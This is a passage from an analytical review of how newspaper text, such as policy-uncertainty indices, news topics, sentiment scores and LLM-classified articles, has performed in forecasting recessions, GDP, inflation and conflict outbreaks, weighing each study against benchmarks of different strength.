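The rule gives a 1 for an index at 150 after a year below 120, but a 0 for an index at 250 that reached 300 eight months ago. It picks out new spikes rather than long plateaus, which seems sensible for an index like EPU that has drifted upwards for decades.

Hathhorn and colleagues got better results from averaging the forecasts of separate models, weighted by how well each model fits, than from first merging the measures into factors. Keijsers and van Dijk compared factors with single measures, so the two findings don't conflict.

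The most detailed recession test that includes the EPU index is from the San Francisco Fed. In *Do Vibes Predict Recessions?*, Petrosky-Nadeau, Sung and Wilson (2026) compared "hard" data, such as output, interest rates and share prices, with "soft" data: the EPU index, a news sentiment index, a Beige Book sentiment score and a consumer survey. Each month from August 1999 to May 2026, they re-estimated their models with the data available at the time and forecast the probability of a recession.

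At the six-month horizon, 43 months were followed by a recession. With a warning threshold of 25 percent, the soft-data model gave a warning in 23 of those months and the hard-data model in 17. The soft-data model also gave 64 false alarms, while the hard-data model gave 17, so about a quarter of the soft-data model's warnings were right, compared with half of the hard-data model's.

Using both kinds of data filtered out many of the false alarms:

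| Forecast made in | Hard data | Soft data | Both | Recession within six months? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2003 | 5% | 70% | 27% | No |
| September 2007 | 21% | 25% | 88% | Yes |
| December 2007 | 22% | 66% | 96% | Yes |
| July 2022 | Near 0% | 61% | 13% | No |

Another false alarm came in late 2011, during the debt-ceiling dispute and the European debt crisis, when the soft-data model's estimate of the risk was above 60 percent. The combined model's estimate reached only 28 percent in September 2011 and had fallen to 10 percent by December. Baker and colleagues used the high EPU values from this period to set the size of their 90-point rise.

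The test covers only three recessions, and one of them, in 2020, began with a pandemic that no one could have predicted from either kind of data. The soft-data results are also for the whole group of measures, so the warnings and false alarms can't be attributed to the EPU index alone.

### Do newspapers repeat what markets already show?

Sceptics argue that share and bond prices should already reflect the information in newspaper articles, because investors read the same articles and trade on them within minutes. The results with bond spreads since 1990 fit this view.

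Market prices cover only part of the economy. The VIX covers only the next 30 days and only listed companies, which account for about a third of private employment in the United States. Between 1990 and mid-2018, the EPU index had a correlation of only 0.41 with the VIX and 0.38 with the excess bond premium, so much of its variation isn't reflected in these market measures. Some of that variation is noise, but the correlations don't show how much.

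For the average company, the newspaper-based EPU index repeated what the options market showed about share price volatility. Baker and colleagues compared the index with the volatility implied by option prices for 5,460 companies in the same quarter, from 1996 to 2012. When they used the index alone, a 10 percent rise went with about 4 percent higher implied volatility. Once they controlled for the options-based VIX, the link almost vanished and turned slightly negative.

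When the Economic Policy Uncertainty index rose, volatility rose more at companies in industries that sell a lot to the federal government, and this gap remained just as large after Baker and colleagues controlled for the VIX. For a company selling a quarter of its output to the government, the rise in the index from 2006 to 2012 was also associated with a fall of 0.68 percentage points in its quarterly investment rate, about a sixth of the typical rate. These are same-quarter relationships, not forecasts. But they suggest that text is most likely to add information when the forecaster needs to know what people are uncertain about, as with defence contractors or hospitals, and less likely to when the target is the whole economy.

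Baker and colleagues also counted the days on which US share prices moved by more than 2.5 percent and the next day's newspapers attributed the move to policy. The yearly count has a correlation of 0.78 with the EPU index. Both series depend on what journalists wrote, so the correlation is weaker support for the index than it appears.

Measures that combine asset prices with economic data, using a theory of how investors behave, have generally forecast investment, hiring and credit better than measures based on text, surveys or prices alone. They have also generally been better at explaining volatility in the share and Treasury bond markets. A model by Alexander David and Pietro Veronesi did best in several of these comparisons. In their model, investors learn about the economy and change how much weight they give to news about inflation, earnings and consumption.

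Much of text's advantage may be over slow official statistics rather than over markets. Petrosky-Nadeau and colleagues tested this by giving their models hard data that nobody had at the time. They scored each model by the area under its precision–recall curve, which measures how well it ranks risky months above safe ones. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one would score about 0.14 at the six-month horizon.

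| Months ahead | Hard data available then | Same, plus soft data | Final hard data | Same, plus soft data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.610 | 0.768 | 0.670 | 0.700 |
| 3 | 0.531 | 0.653 | 0.562 | 0.630 |
| 6 | 0.478 | 0.559 | 0.503 | 0.509 |
| 12 | 0.315 | 0.382 | 0.538 | 0.388 |

The hard data already include share prices and interest rates, which are available immediately and never revised. Soft data still improved the real-time forecasts at every horizon, so they added information beyond market prices. When the forecasts used final hard data instead, soft data barely helped at six months and made the forecasts worse at twelve.

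Petrosky-Nadeau and colleagues conclude that soft data partly stand in for late statistics and partly contain separate information, at least up to six months ahead. The first claim is convincing. The second rests on gains of 0.030, 0.068 and 0.006, and there is reason to distrust differences of this size. In the same table, with soft data included, replacing early hard data with better, final data made the forecasts worse at one, three and six months, probably by chance, because there were only three recessions to learn from.

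### The tariff shock of 2025

In 2025 these indices could be tested on events that happened after they were built. The trade policy uncertainty index of Caldara and colleagues reached a record of about 1,000 (one article in ten matched its search terms) in April, when the United States put a tariff of 10 percent on most imports and announced rates of up to 50 percent for some countries. The EPU index also spiked, but less sharply.

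Schröder describes the damage that standard linear models predicted from the trade index as implausibly large, and blames both the index and the models, which extrapolate from a past that may no longer apply. The index was subdued from 1990 to 2016, so the main episode available for estimating its effects is the first trade conflict between the United States and China in 2018–20, which was immediately followed by the pandemic.

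In the combined model of Petrosky-Nadeau and colleagues, the risk of a recession within six months was 47 percent in April 2025 and 45 percent in May. Soft data alone would have raised the May estimate from a baseline of about 8 percent to 46 percent. The yield curve, the gap between long and short interest rates, had also been pointing towards a recession, so this time some of the hard data supported the high estimate instead of lowering it.

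No recession followed. Londono and Ma (2026), in *Downside and Upside Economic Uncertainty*, note that US GDP grew at an annual rate of 3.8 percent in the second quarter of 2025, although many forecasters had expected a slowdown. In October the International Monetary Fund still projected growth of 2.0 percent for the year. Trade also held up, and in November 2026 Qin sought to explain why in *Why Has Global Trade Remained Resilient Despite High Trade Policy Uncertainty?*

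The details are less flattering to the optimists. Londono and Ma forecast a large set of US series from more than 200 predictors and counted how many turned out better than expected in the first half of 2025:

| Group of series | Share better than forecast |
|---|---|
| Trade flows | 77% |
| Prices and inflation | 56% |
| Output | 38% |
| Investment | 34% |
| Consumption | 34% |
| Housing | 32% |
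| Employment | 23% |

Only the trade figures were much better than expected, and they are hard to interpret because Londono and Ma measure trade by net exports, which rise when imports fall. A drop in imports after companies had stocked up ahead of the tariffs would therefore count as good news, and would also raise measured GDP growth. Most investment and employment series came in below forecast, which is the direction the original EPU estimates imply. However, Londono and Ma consider the errors in jobs and housing normal by historical standards, and a cooling labour market has many possible causes.

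One false alarm is weak evidence against the models. A 47 percent forecast of recession still means that no recession is slightly more likely than not. The actual outcome, no recession, had a probability of 53 percent under that forecast and 92 percent under a forecast that stayed at the 8 percent baseline, so it favours the baseline by a factor of about 1.7. It counts for more alongside 2003, 2011 and 2022, when soft data also pointed to a recession that did not come.

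The ECB responded by correcting the index, which made its spikes much lower. Schröder put the corrected version into a VAR with GDP, investment and consumer prices. In this model, GDP in the United States and in the rest of the world would be about 0.1 percentage points lower by the end of 2027 if trade uncertainty fell back to its level during the first trade conflict, and about 0.2 points lower if it stayed high for longer. ECB staff used the corrected index in both their baseline projections and their scenarios for the euro area.

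These numbers are easier to believe than the earlier ones, but no forecast test has confirmed them, and probably none ever will. An effect of 0.2 points over nearly three years is far too small to detect in GDP data, which statisticians can revise by more than that for a single quarter. The estimate could also be small because the correction removes some real uncertainty about trade policy.

In January 2026, the overall series that Baker and colleagues publish with their category indices jumped again, by 97 points. If the whole rise was unexpected, scaling up the original VAR estimates, which use the index in points, gives a fall of about 1.2 percent in industrial production and more than 6 percent in investment. In logarithms, the jump is only about a third as large as the rise from 2006 to 2012, which would cut both predictions to about a third.

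The macroeconomic and financial uncertainty measures gave no such warning at the end of 2025. According to *Uncertainty Data*, the page where their creators publish updates, they fell by 4.4 and 6.3 percent between June and December, while newspaper coverage of policy uncertainty was still almost three times its 1985–2009 average. Brookings' *October 2026 update to TIGER* (2026) described global growth as having stabilised, though still threatened by trade tensions, inflation and public debt. So far, the measures based on the economy's predictability have described these two years better than newspaper coverage has.

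## How well news sentiment, news topics and official reports have forecast

Besides uncertainty, forecasters can use text to track how much newspapers write about housing or health care, or whether they describe the economy as strong or weak. Researchers have tested such indices against very different benchmarks, and the benchmark often affects the result more than the text does.

Most of these studies report root mean squared errors, the square roots of the mean squared errors used earlier. A ratio of 0.9 in root mean squared error corresponds to 0.81 in mean squared error, so the same improvement looks about half as large in these studies.

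### Eighty topics against a hundred indicators

Ellingsen, Larsen and Thorsrud (2020), in *News media vs. FRED-MD for macroeconomic forecasting*, compared news topics with ordinary economic data as predictors. They used a topic model to divide the text of 22.5 million Dow Jones newswire articles, published between 1985 and 2020, into 80 topics, such as petroleum, cars and personal finance. Each topic's monthly share of the news became a predictor. The economic data came from FRED-MD, a standard collection of more than 100 monthly US indicators covering output, jobs, housing, prices, interest rates and share prices.

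Ellingsen and colleagues used each set to forecast quarterly growth in US GDP, consumption and business investment from 1996 to early 2020, for the current quarter and the next two. They were unusually careful to use only information available at each date, relying on stored vintages of the indicators and fitting the topics only to articles from before 1996.

The study compared forecasts from news with forecasts from economic indicators nine times for each variable, once for each combination of horizon and month of the quarter. For consumption, news had the smaller error in seven of the nine comparisons, and most of those differences were statistically clear. For investment, the economic indicators had the smaller error in all nine. For GDP, news usually had a slightly smaller error, but there was no clear difference.

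These comparisons use the best of three statistical methods for news and the best of three for indicators, chosen after the results were known. This probably makes news look better relative to indicators than it should, because its accuracy depended more on the method. A second test avoids the problem by weighting all six forecasts at each date by their accuracy until then. In the first month of a quarter, the news forecasts together received more than 70 percent of the weight for consumption and more than 50 percent for GDP during most of the period from 2002. Even for investment, they received more than 20 percent one and two quarters ahead.

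Ellingsen and colleagues suggest that news helps forecast consumption because households learn about the economy from the media, whereas professionals make most investment decisions. Personal finance, the bond market and health care were among the most influential topics, which fits this explanation, although petroleum and cars could easily have been made to fit it too. The low correlation between the topics and existing statistics on retail sales and consumption is better support, because it means that news may contain information those statistics lack.

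The topics that help a forecast change quickly. The lasso, one of the three methods, drops weak predictors by setting their coefficients to zero. It kept only about 5 percent of the news predictors at a time and replaced them sooner than it replaced the economic indicators. A forecaster who picks the best topics once and keeps them may therefore lose much of the gain. Multiplying each topic by the tone of its articles, as Thorsrud did for Norway, made the consumption forecasts worse.

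Other topic studies also report predictive power. In *The Value of News*, Larsen and Thorsrud (2015) found that news topics predicted Norwegian output and asset prices, but their topics contain hindsight, as do those in Thorsrud's later study. In *Business News and Business Cycles*, Bybee, Kelly, Manela and Xiu (2024) applied a topic model to more than 800,000 Wall Street Journal articles. Kwon, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Parsing the Pulse*, say this study found that attention to recession topics closely tracks output and employment and significantly improves forecasts of the business cycle. The close tracking alone would be weak evidence of predictive power, since newspapers report output and employment figures when they come out.

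### The same forecasts against three benchmarks

Ellingsen and colleagues also compared their best news forecasts with three benchmarks. One assumes constant growth, and another is an autoregression, which uses only the variable's own past values. The third is the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly poll run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. The table gives the range of error ratios over the nine cases. A ratio below 1 means the news forecasts were more accurate.

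| Benchmark | Consumption | GDP | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant growth | 0.46–0.88 | 0.61–0.89 | 0.69–0.84 |
| Autoregression | 0.86–0.94 | 0.93–1.00 | 0.88–1.05 |
| Professional forecasters | 1.09–1.20 | 1.13–1.39 | 1.38–1.54 |

The news forecasts are the same in every row. For GDP, they look much better than a constant-growth forecast, barely better than an autoregression, and clearly worse than professional forecasters' predictions.

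The lowest ratios for consumption and GDP, such as 0.46, all come from the third month of the quarter. The news forecasts' errors hardly changed between the second month and the third, so the constant-growth forecast's error for consumption must have nearly doubled even though more data had arrived, which looks like a quirk of the calculation. Without the third month, the consumption ratios range from 0.80 to 0.88.

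News may still be useful for forecasting, even though the forecasts based on it were less accurate than the professionals'. The professionals read newspapers as well as statistics, and they beat the best forecasts based on economic indicators in much the same way. This comparison doesn't show whether adding news would improve the survey forecast, which matters more to a forecaster who already has the survey.

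### Sentiment about one subject at a time

A general sentiment score combines everything in an article. Barbaglia, Consoli and Manzan (2022), in *Forecasting with Economic News*, instead scored only the words connected to a chosen term. If an article reports that the economy is becoming more vulnerable, their program finds "economy", follows the grammar to "more vulnerable", and looks up those words in a dictionary of 3,181 terms that 15 people had rated from −1 to 1. The program ignores what the article says about other subjects, such as a company's profits.

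They applied this to 6.6 million articles published in six US newspapers from 1980 to 2019 and built daily indicators for six subjects: the economy, the financial sector, inflation, manufacturing, monetary policy and unemployment. Each indicator is a sum of scores, so it reflects the amount of coverage as well as its tone.

Barbaglia and colleagues forecast four US variables from 2002 to 2019, using the data as published at the time. Their benchmark was fairly strong. It contained past values of the outcome and three published indices, one summarising 85 monthly economic series, one summarising 105 financial series, and one tracking business conditions daily. Two of these indices did not yet exist in 2002, which if anything gave the benchmark an advantage.

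No sentiment indicator significantly improved the GDP forecasts. For the three monthly variables, some did:

- Sentiment about manufacturing, monetary policy and unemployment helped predict industrial production.
- Sentiment about the economy helped predict employment.
- Sentiment about the financial sector helped predict consumer price inflation.

Five of the 24 combinations succeeded at the 10 percent level, when two or three would be expected to do so by chance if the indicators were useless. The average of the six forecasts is more convincing evidence, because it required no choice of indicator and was significantly better than the benchmark for all three monthly variables. Using the lasso to select from all the indicators worked only for employment.

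Adding sentiment improved accuracy only slightly, cutting the root mean squared error by at most 5.5 percent for GDP and inflation, 2.7 percent for employment and 1.2 percent for industrial production. It is unclear whether these figures come from the out-of-sample test or from the fit to past data, so the improvement in real forecasts may have been smaller.

The averaged forecast also beat one based on the San Francisco Fed's general news sentiment index, for all four variables. This is some evidence for scoring subjects separately, but averaging six forecasts reduces errors whatever they are based on. For GDP, none of the six indicators on its own beat the general index.

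### Five European economies

The same three researchers found larger gains in Europe. For *Forecasting GDP in Europe with Textual Data*, they collected 27 million articles from 26 newspapers in France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom. They machine-translated the articles into English to use the same grammar rules and dictionary.

The forecasts covered GDP growth from 2007 to 2019, at horizons from 15 days to about 16 months before the official release. In several countries, adding a sentiment indicator cut the mean squared error by more than 20 percent at some horizons (a little over 10 percent in root mean squared error). In Germany and the United Kingdom, only financial sentiment cut the mean squared error by more than 10 percent, and only at a few horizons.

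Averaging worked well here too. At horizons beyond about five and a half months, the average of the six forecasts was significantly better than the benchmark in all five countries. At shorter horizons it was better in every country except Italy.

Individual indicators were less reliable. In the United Kingdom, five of the six passed the test at short horizons and none at long ones. The paper links the differences between countries to national concerns, such as German worries about inflation. Six indicators, five countries and two groups of horizons give 60 results, of which 22 were significant at the 10 percent level. That is far more than the six or so expected by chance, but the link between any one country and a subject could still be luck.

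The benchmark included six confidence surveys, which strengthens the result. Its other predictors were past GDP growth, industrial production, consumer prices and unemployment, but it had no interest rates, bond spreads or share prices. Sentiment about banks and monetary policy was among the most useful, particularly in Spain, Italy and France. The period included the euro area debt crisis, so this sentiment may have carried the same information as bond spreads, which any forecaster could look up. The American benchmark did include financial conditions, and the gains in GDP forecast accuracy over that benchmark were not significant.

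The test also could not fully recreate what forecasters knew in the recession of 2008–09, because the database the researchers used stores vintages (the data as they stood at each date) of the monthly indicators only from 2011 and of GDP only from 2016.

### Do the gains come from crises?

In Europe, news sentiment has improved forecasts mostly during recessions. For Spain, Italy and France, the improvements were concentrated in the recessions of 2008–09 and 2011–13. For Germany, sentiment about the economy helped most in 2011–13. The United Kingdom is an exception, since the one clear improvement there came around 2015.

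The American results are more mixed. Barbaglia and colleagues found that sentiment improved forecasts in some periods and added nothing in others. Only one of the three main periods in which it helped was a recession; the others were around 2004 and in 2015–16. In the topic study, forecasts based on news improved relative to those based on economic indicators during and after the 2008–09 recession, though news already gave better forecasts of consumption before it.

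Kalamara, Turrell and colleagues tested British newspaper text in *Making Text Count* (2022) and also found that it improved forecasts mainly in periods of stress. This is probably because last month's statistics are a poor guide to this month when the economy turns quickly, while newspapers report layoffs and bank failures within a day.

Professional forecasters have the same advantage. In the study by Ellingsen and colleagues, they outperformed the news forecasts of consumption almost entirely during the 2008–09 recession. A statistical model gives news the weight that worked best on average over many years, but a person can decide that this month's news matters more than usual. The European study suggests letting the model's coefficient on sentiment vary too, depending on how many articles discuss the subject that day. None of these studies tested the idea, and a few recessions would provide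 little data for estimating how the coefficient should change.

### Growth and inflation sentiment from language models

Kwon and colleagues, at the Bank for International Settlements, built their indices with two small OpenAI models. They started with about 200,000 Wall Street Journal articles on the US economy and markets, from January 2000 to April 2025. They used GPT-4.1 mini to filter the articles by their short summaries, keeping 47,000 relevant to growth and 28,000 relevant to inflation. They then used GPT-5 mini to classify the full text of each article by whether it pointed to higher or lower growth or inflation, and why.

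These indices differ from most others because the model attributes each movement to demand, supply or both, and then to narrower causes such as monetary policy, commodity prices or disrupted supply chains. A report that shoppers are cutting back counts as weak demand, which lowers both growth and inflation, while a report that a port has closed counts as a supply problem, which lowers growth but raises inflation. In these indices, both demand and supply pushed inflation up after the pandemic, while trade policy accounts for almost all of the jump in early 2025.

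The demand parts of the two indices have a correlation of 0.78, and the supply parts have a correlation of −0.55. Kwon and colleagues present this as a check on the method, since they ran the growth and inflation classifications separately. But they instructed the model that demand moves growth and inflation in the same direction and supply moves them in opposite directions, so the signs are partly built in. The close match with an independent breakdown of US inflation, calculated from prices and quantities, is better evidence for the method.

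The forecast test covers only the two overall indices, so whether the split between supply and demand improves forecasts is still unknown. Starting about halfway through the sample, the test compares each index with two simple benchmarks. The first is a one-month equation applied repeatedly, with each forecast as the input for the next. The second, a local projection, estimates a separate equation for each horizon. Both contain only the latest value of the variable being forecast.

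Here are the errors for the Chicago Fed's index of national activity:

| Months ahead | Repeated equation | With sentiment | Separate equations | With sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 6 | 1.24 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| 12 | 1.82 | 1.04 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 24 | 5.15 | 1.11 | 0.84 | 0.82 |

At 24 months, sentiment reduced the error of the repeated equation by 78 percent and that of the separate equations by 1.5 percent. The first figure is so large because the repeated equation forecast very badly without sentiment. Even with sentiment, it was less accurate than the separate equation without sentiment. The cause was probably something like a one-month coefficient slightly above 1, which would make the forecast explode when the equation is repeated 24 times, because 1.05 to the 24th power is about 3.2.

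The inflation results hold up better. With separate equations, sentiment cut the forecast error for consumer price inflation by 13 to 16 percent at horizons of up to six months, but did not reduce it at 12 months. For core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, sentiment still cut the error by about 7 percent at 12 months.

A demanding benchmark would also include oil prices and surveys of expected inflation, which could easily account for some of that gain. The test covers only one large rise in inflation, after the pandemic, and Kwon and colleagues mention no data vintages. They submitted each article to the model separately so that later articles couldn't influence its score. But the model could still use what it had learned in training about the inflation of 2021 and 2022, so look-ahead bias could have improved the forecasts that mattered most.

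### What a random walk does to the result

The largest gains come from Canada. In *Monetary Policy in the Media Spotlight*, Ayivodji, Briand and colleagues (2026) turned more than 50,000 newspaper articles about monetary policy into 244 predictors by combining 20 topics with measures of tone, uncertainty and whether each sentence concerned the past, present or future. They averaged the forecasts of many machine-learning models and tested them from 2003 to 2023, one to eight quarters ahead.

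Across the models and sets of predictors, forecast errors for GDP growth were 0.64 to 0.77 times those of the benchmark. For inflation, they were 0.61 to 0.96 times the benchmark's at most horizons, with no improvement on the benchmark four quarters ahead. Forecasts that combined topics with tense and either tone or uncertainty were the most accurate.

The benchmark was a random walk. Applied to growth, this means predicting that the latest rate will simply continue, which is a poor way to forecast GDP. Suppose growth varies around a constant average with variance $\sigma^2$ and each quarter is independent of the last. A forecast that always gives the average then has a mean squared error of $\sigma^2$. The random walk's is $2\sigma^2$, because it adds the random variation of the latest quarter to that of the quarter being forecast. The ratio of the root mean squared errors is

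$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{2\sigma^2}} = 0.71$$

A forecaster who used no news text and always predicted average growth would therefore have a ratio of 0.71, in the middle of the Canadian range. If growth tends to persist from one quarter to the next, the random walk does better and the ratio rises, reaching 0.85 when the correlation between the two quarters is 0.3.

The pandemic has the opposite effect. If output falls by 10 percent in one quarter and rises by 9 percent in the next, the random walk misses the recovery by 19 points, while a constant forecast of 0.5 percent misses it by 8.5. A couple of such quarters can dominate the results of a 20-year test.

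None of this shows that the Canadian indicators lack information. Ayivodji and colleagues wanted to know whether the indicators contain any "beyond what conventional macro predictors already deliver", and a comparison with a random walk can't show that because a random walk includes no such predictors. It would be better to compare the indicators first with an autoregression, then with a model that includes interest rates, surveys and American data. The meaning of "random walk" also needs checking in each paper, since Ellingsen and colleagues use the abbreviation "RW" for their constant-growth benchmark.

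The inflation results have an odd pattern, with the largest gains two and six quarters ahead and none at four. Seasonal price changes would produce a similar pattern, because a random walk would then forecast summer from winter at two and six quarters, which makes it easy to beat, and winter from winter at four. Repeating the test with seasonally adjusted prices would show whether seasonality is the cause.

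Ayivodji and colleagues were more careful than most about look-ahead bias. They also scored the articles with six large generative models, but they warn against using those scores in forecasts because the models' training data run to 2023 or 2024. They consider FinBERT largely safe because its underlying model was trained on text up to 2018. But most of the test period is before 2018, so FinBERT's scores could still reflect some hindsight about the 2008 crisis. Their dictionary scores avoid most of this problem.

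### The Beige Book as a recession signal

The Beige Book describes the economy well, but there is much less evidence that it can be used to predict a recession. A recession warning must come at least a quarter ahead, and Du and colleagues found no clear link between the Beige Book's tone and the next quarter's growth once they added their other predictors.

Most of their forecast gains since 2020 were also too uncertain to distinguish from chance. The Beige Book comes out only eight times a year, so one would expect roughly this result even if it did improve forecasts.

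The San Francisco Fed's recession test included the Beige Book score only as one of several kinds of soft data, so it doesn't show how much the score contributed. The simplest way to find out would be to remove the score and run the test again.

For now, the Beige Book seems most useful as a check on an estimate of the current quarter. If a model estimates the chance of recession at 40 percent while businesses across the country report steady orders, the forecaster has a reason to re-examine which inputs produced that figure.

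### Why the tone of a forecast can predict its errors

Before each policy meeting, the Federal Reserve's staff write a long commentary to accompany their numerical forecasts. Sharpe, Sinha and Hollrah (2023), in *The power of narrative sentiment in economic forecasts*, measured how optimistic or pessimistic the wording was and compared it with the errors in the numbers. In simplified form, the test is

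$$y_{t+h} - \hat{y}_{t+h} = a + b\,\text{Tone}_t + \varepsilon_{t+h}$$

where $\hat{y}_{t+h}$ is the staff's forecast and $y_{t+h}$ the outcome. If the numbers already contained everything in the text, $b$ would be zero. Instead, when the text was more optimistic, GDP growth tended to exceed the forecast and unemployment tended to fall below it, up to four quarters ahead. Tone also predicted errors in private-sector forecasts.

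This test is harder than most in this section because the benchmark is a forecast by professionals, who beat both the news topics and the economic indicators in the comparison by Ellingsen and colleagues.

One reason economists might put information in their text but not in their numbers is that a single number can't describe a lopsided risk. Suppose the staff see an 80 percent chance of 2.5 percent growth and a 20 percent chance of a recession, with output shrinking 2 percent. The most likely outcome is 2.5, but the average is 0.8 × 2.5 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.6. If they publish 2.5 and discuss the recession risk in the text, growth will fall short of their forecast by 0.9 points on average whenever the text describes a risk like this.

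The evidence fits this explanation. An early version of *The Power of Narratives in Economic Forecasts* attributes most of the forecasting power to warnings of downside risks. The revised version (Sharpe, Sinha and Hollrah, 2020) adds that tone was most informative when uncertainty was high and the staff already expected weak growth, which is when the average and the most likely outcome should differ most.

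Another possibility is that staff revise their numbers too slowly. A new growth forecast has to agree with the forecasts for jobs, spending and prices, and staff may hesitate to make a large revision that they might have to reverse six weeks later. Changing the wording of the text is easier. If this is part of the reason, a gloomy text should also predict that staff will lower their numbers at the next meeting. The remedy would then be bolder revisions, whereas the first explanation calls for publishing the risks alongside the forecast.

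Optimistic text in these documents also predicted higher share returns, perhaps because the documents were published after a five-year delay and investors could not have read them. The staff could, but a relationship estimated from many years of errors is harder to see at the time than afterwards. To correct a forecast in 1995, they would have had to estimate $b$ from errors made before 1995.

### Which gains survive a stronger benchmark

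The table gives each study's largest reported reduction in root mean squared error, so typical gains are smaller. The figure for Kwon and colleagues comes from the separate equations.

| Study | Test period | Benchmark | Largest reduction | Data available at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ayivodji and colleagues, Canada | 2003–2023 | Random walk | 36% for GDP, 39% for inflation | Not stated in the main text |
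| Kwon and colleagues, US | About 2012–2025 | Latest value of the variable | 7% for growth, 16% for inflation | No vintages mentioned |
| Ellingsen and colleagues, US | 1996–2020 | Past values of the variable | 7% for GDP, 14% for consumption | Yes |
| *Forecasting GDP in Europe with Textual Data* | 2007–2019 | Past values, three indicators, six surveys | A little over 10% for GDP | Partly |
| Barbaglia and colleagues, US | 2002–2019 | Past values, three broad indices | 5.5% for GDP and inflation | Mostly |
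| Ellingsen and colleagues, US | 1996–2020 | Professional forecasters | None | Yes |

The gains mostly shrink as the benchmarks improve. Comparing rows is risky because the countries, periods and variables differ, but the gains also shrink within single studies, where only the benchmark changes. When the benchmark is stronger, Ellingsen and colleagues' GDP forecasts go from clearly better than the benchmark to clearly worse, and Kwon and colleagues' largest gain almost disappears.

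In the two studies that used past data most carefully, news did not significantly improve on broad economic indicators in forecasting US GDP. News did better for consumption, employment and near-term inflation, and worst for business investment. The EPU index also forecast business investment less well than its reputation suggested once Rogers and Xu added bond spreads.

News tends to do best relative to economic indicators when forecasting GDP and consumption one or more quarters ahead, or early in the current quarter, mainly because forecasts from the indicators are less accurate then. Between the first and third months of a quarter, the error of the best indicator-based nowcasts of consumption fell by about 20 percent, while the news forecasts barely improved.

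## News text in forecasts of conflict and food crises

Forecasters of US GDP can use more than a hundred monthly series. Forecasters of violence in Burkina Faso or hunger in a district of South Sudan have far fewer, and some of those are published years late. News text is therefore more likely to add information that the other data lack, but newspapers also cover these places less.

### From newspaper topics to outbreaks of violence

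Mueller and Rauh (2021), in *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, forecast outbreaks of political violence in about 190 countries. They collected 4.3 million English-language articles that prominently named a country or its capital. About 82 percent came from BBC Monitor, which translates broadcasts, newspapers and social media from more than 150 countries. Their method has five steps:

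1. Fit a topic model with 30 topics to all the articles published so far.
2. Calculate each topic's share of the month's news about each country. Add the number of words, and a running total of each topic's shares in which every older month counts 20 percent less.
3. Add three measures of past violence: the months since the last battle death, since the last month with at least 50 deaths, and since the last with at least 500.
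4. Train a random forest to estimate the probability of an outbreak next month. A random forest averages hundreds of decision trees, each of which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the last death was more than a year ago.
5. Move forward one month and repeat everything, including the topic model, so that no forecast uses later articles.

An outbreak is a month with at least one death after a month with none. The test ran from February 2005 to August 2020. Mueller and Rauh measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve (AUC). This is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen month before an outbreak than to a randomly chosen quiet month, so random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

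| Predictors | All outbreaks | Outbreaks after ten years of peace |
|---|---|---|
| News text | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Past violence | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Just after fighting stops, the risk that it resumes within the next month is close to 40 percent, and almost 90 percent of outbreaks happen within two years of the previous violence. Three numbers about past violence are therefore enough to forecast most outbreaks, and the news text adds nothing. After ten years of peace, the monthly risk is about 0.2 percent, and past violence is almost useless for forecasting. The text model starts to forecast better than the violence model about 30 months after the last death.

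News about terrorism is almost twice as common before these rare outbreaks of conflict as in peaceful months. News about economics, trade and transport becomes less common, which a count of alarming words would not show.

For outbreaks within the next year, the text model's lead in long-peaceful countries shrinks to 0.73 against 0.62, a difference that could be chance. For months with at least 50 deaths, past violence did about as well as text (0.83 and 0.81), even in countries that had gone ten years without such a month. These countries may still have had small clashes the month before, which were included in the violence model's data in this test.

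The algorithm also matters a great deal. With text and past violence combined, AUC in the long-peaceful countries ranged from 0.54 for a neural network to 0.81 for a method based on decision trees. The text method may matter too. *Text as Data for Crisis-Early Warning* (Walterskirchen, 2026) compared dictionaries, topic models, a transformer and other methods, and concluded that forecasters should consider several, depending on their texts and other predictors.

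### Why most warnings are false

Rare outbreaks cause the same problem for a classifier as rare articles do. Suppose the classifier catches 80 percent of outbreaks and raises a false alarm in 5 percent of quiet months. If outbreaks come in 1 percent of months, it raises 495 false alarms for every 80 outbreaks it catches, so only 14 percent of its warnings are correct.

The same classifier looks very different at the outbreak rates that Mueller and Rauh report:

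| Situation | Months with an outbreak | Caught per 10,000 months | False alarms | Warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After ten years of peace | 0.2% | 16 | 499 | 3% |
| The example above | 1% | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| All months without ongoing violence | 3.8% | 304 | 481 | 39% |
| Just after fighting stops | 40% | 3,200 | 300 | 91% |

AUC doesn't reveal this problem because it doesn't depend on how rare outbreaks are. For half its warnings to be right when outbreaks occur in 1 percent of months, the classifier would have to cut its false alarms from 5 percent of quiet months to 0.8 percent.

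*Saving Human Lives* (2014) describes a search of Google's newspaper archive, which found that news about international tensions typically rose well before wars between states. A forecaster also needs to know how often such news rose without a war following, and looking only at the periods before past wars doesn't show this.

A warning that is usually wrong can still be worth acting on. If preventive action costs $I$, works with probability $p$ and avoids damage $D$ when it works, it pays off when

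$$\text{risk} > \frac{I}{p\,D}$$

Mueller and Rauh assume that intervening costs $1 billion and that an outbreak does $100 billion of damage. The threshold for intervening is then a 4 percent risk if prevention works a quarter of the time, and a 20 percent risk if it works one time in twenty. They estimate that acting on their forecasts would have saved $13 trillion in the first case and $1 trillion in the second. These totals are hard to believe because they are based on $100 billion of damage from every outbreak, even one that causes only one death.

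Some warnings scored as false alarms were also partly right. The estimated risk rose in Lesotho during the political crisis of 2014, when there was gunfire and talk of a coup, but the conflict database recorded no outbreak. In Tunisia and Cameroon, the risk passed the threshold long before violence began, and those early warnings all count as wrong in a monthly test, as would a warning that led to successful prevention. The forecasts clearly missed the outbreak in Belarus in August 2020.

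Users need to know the false alarm rate before they rely on a forecast. The World Resources Institute cautions that half of the conflict predictions in its *Conflict Forecast* (2024), a map layer not based on news text, are false positives.

### What the public forecasts have achieved

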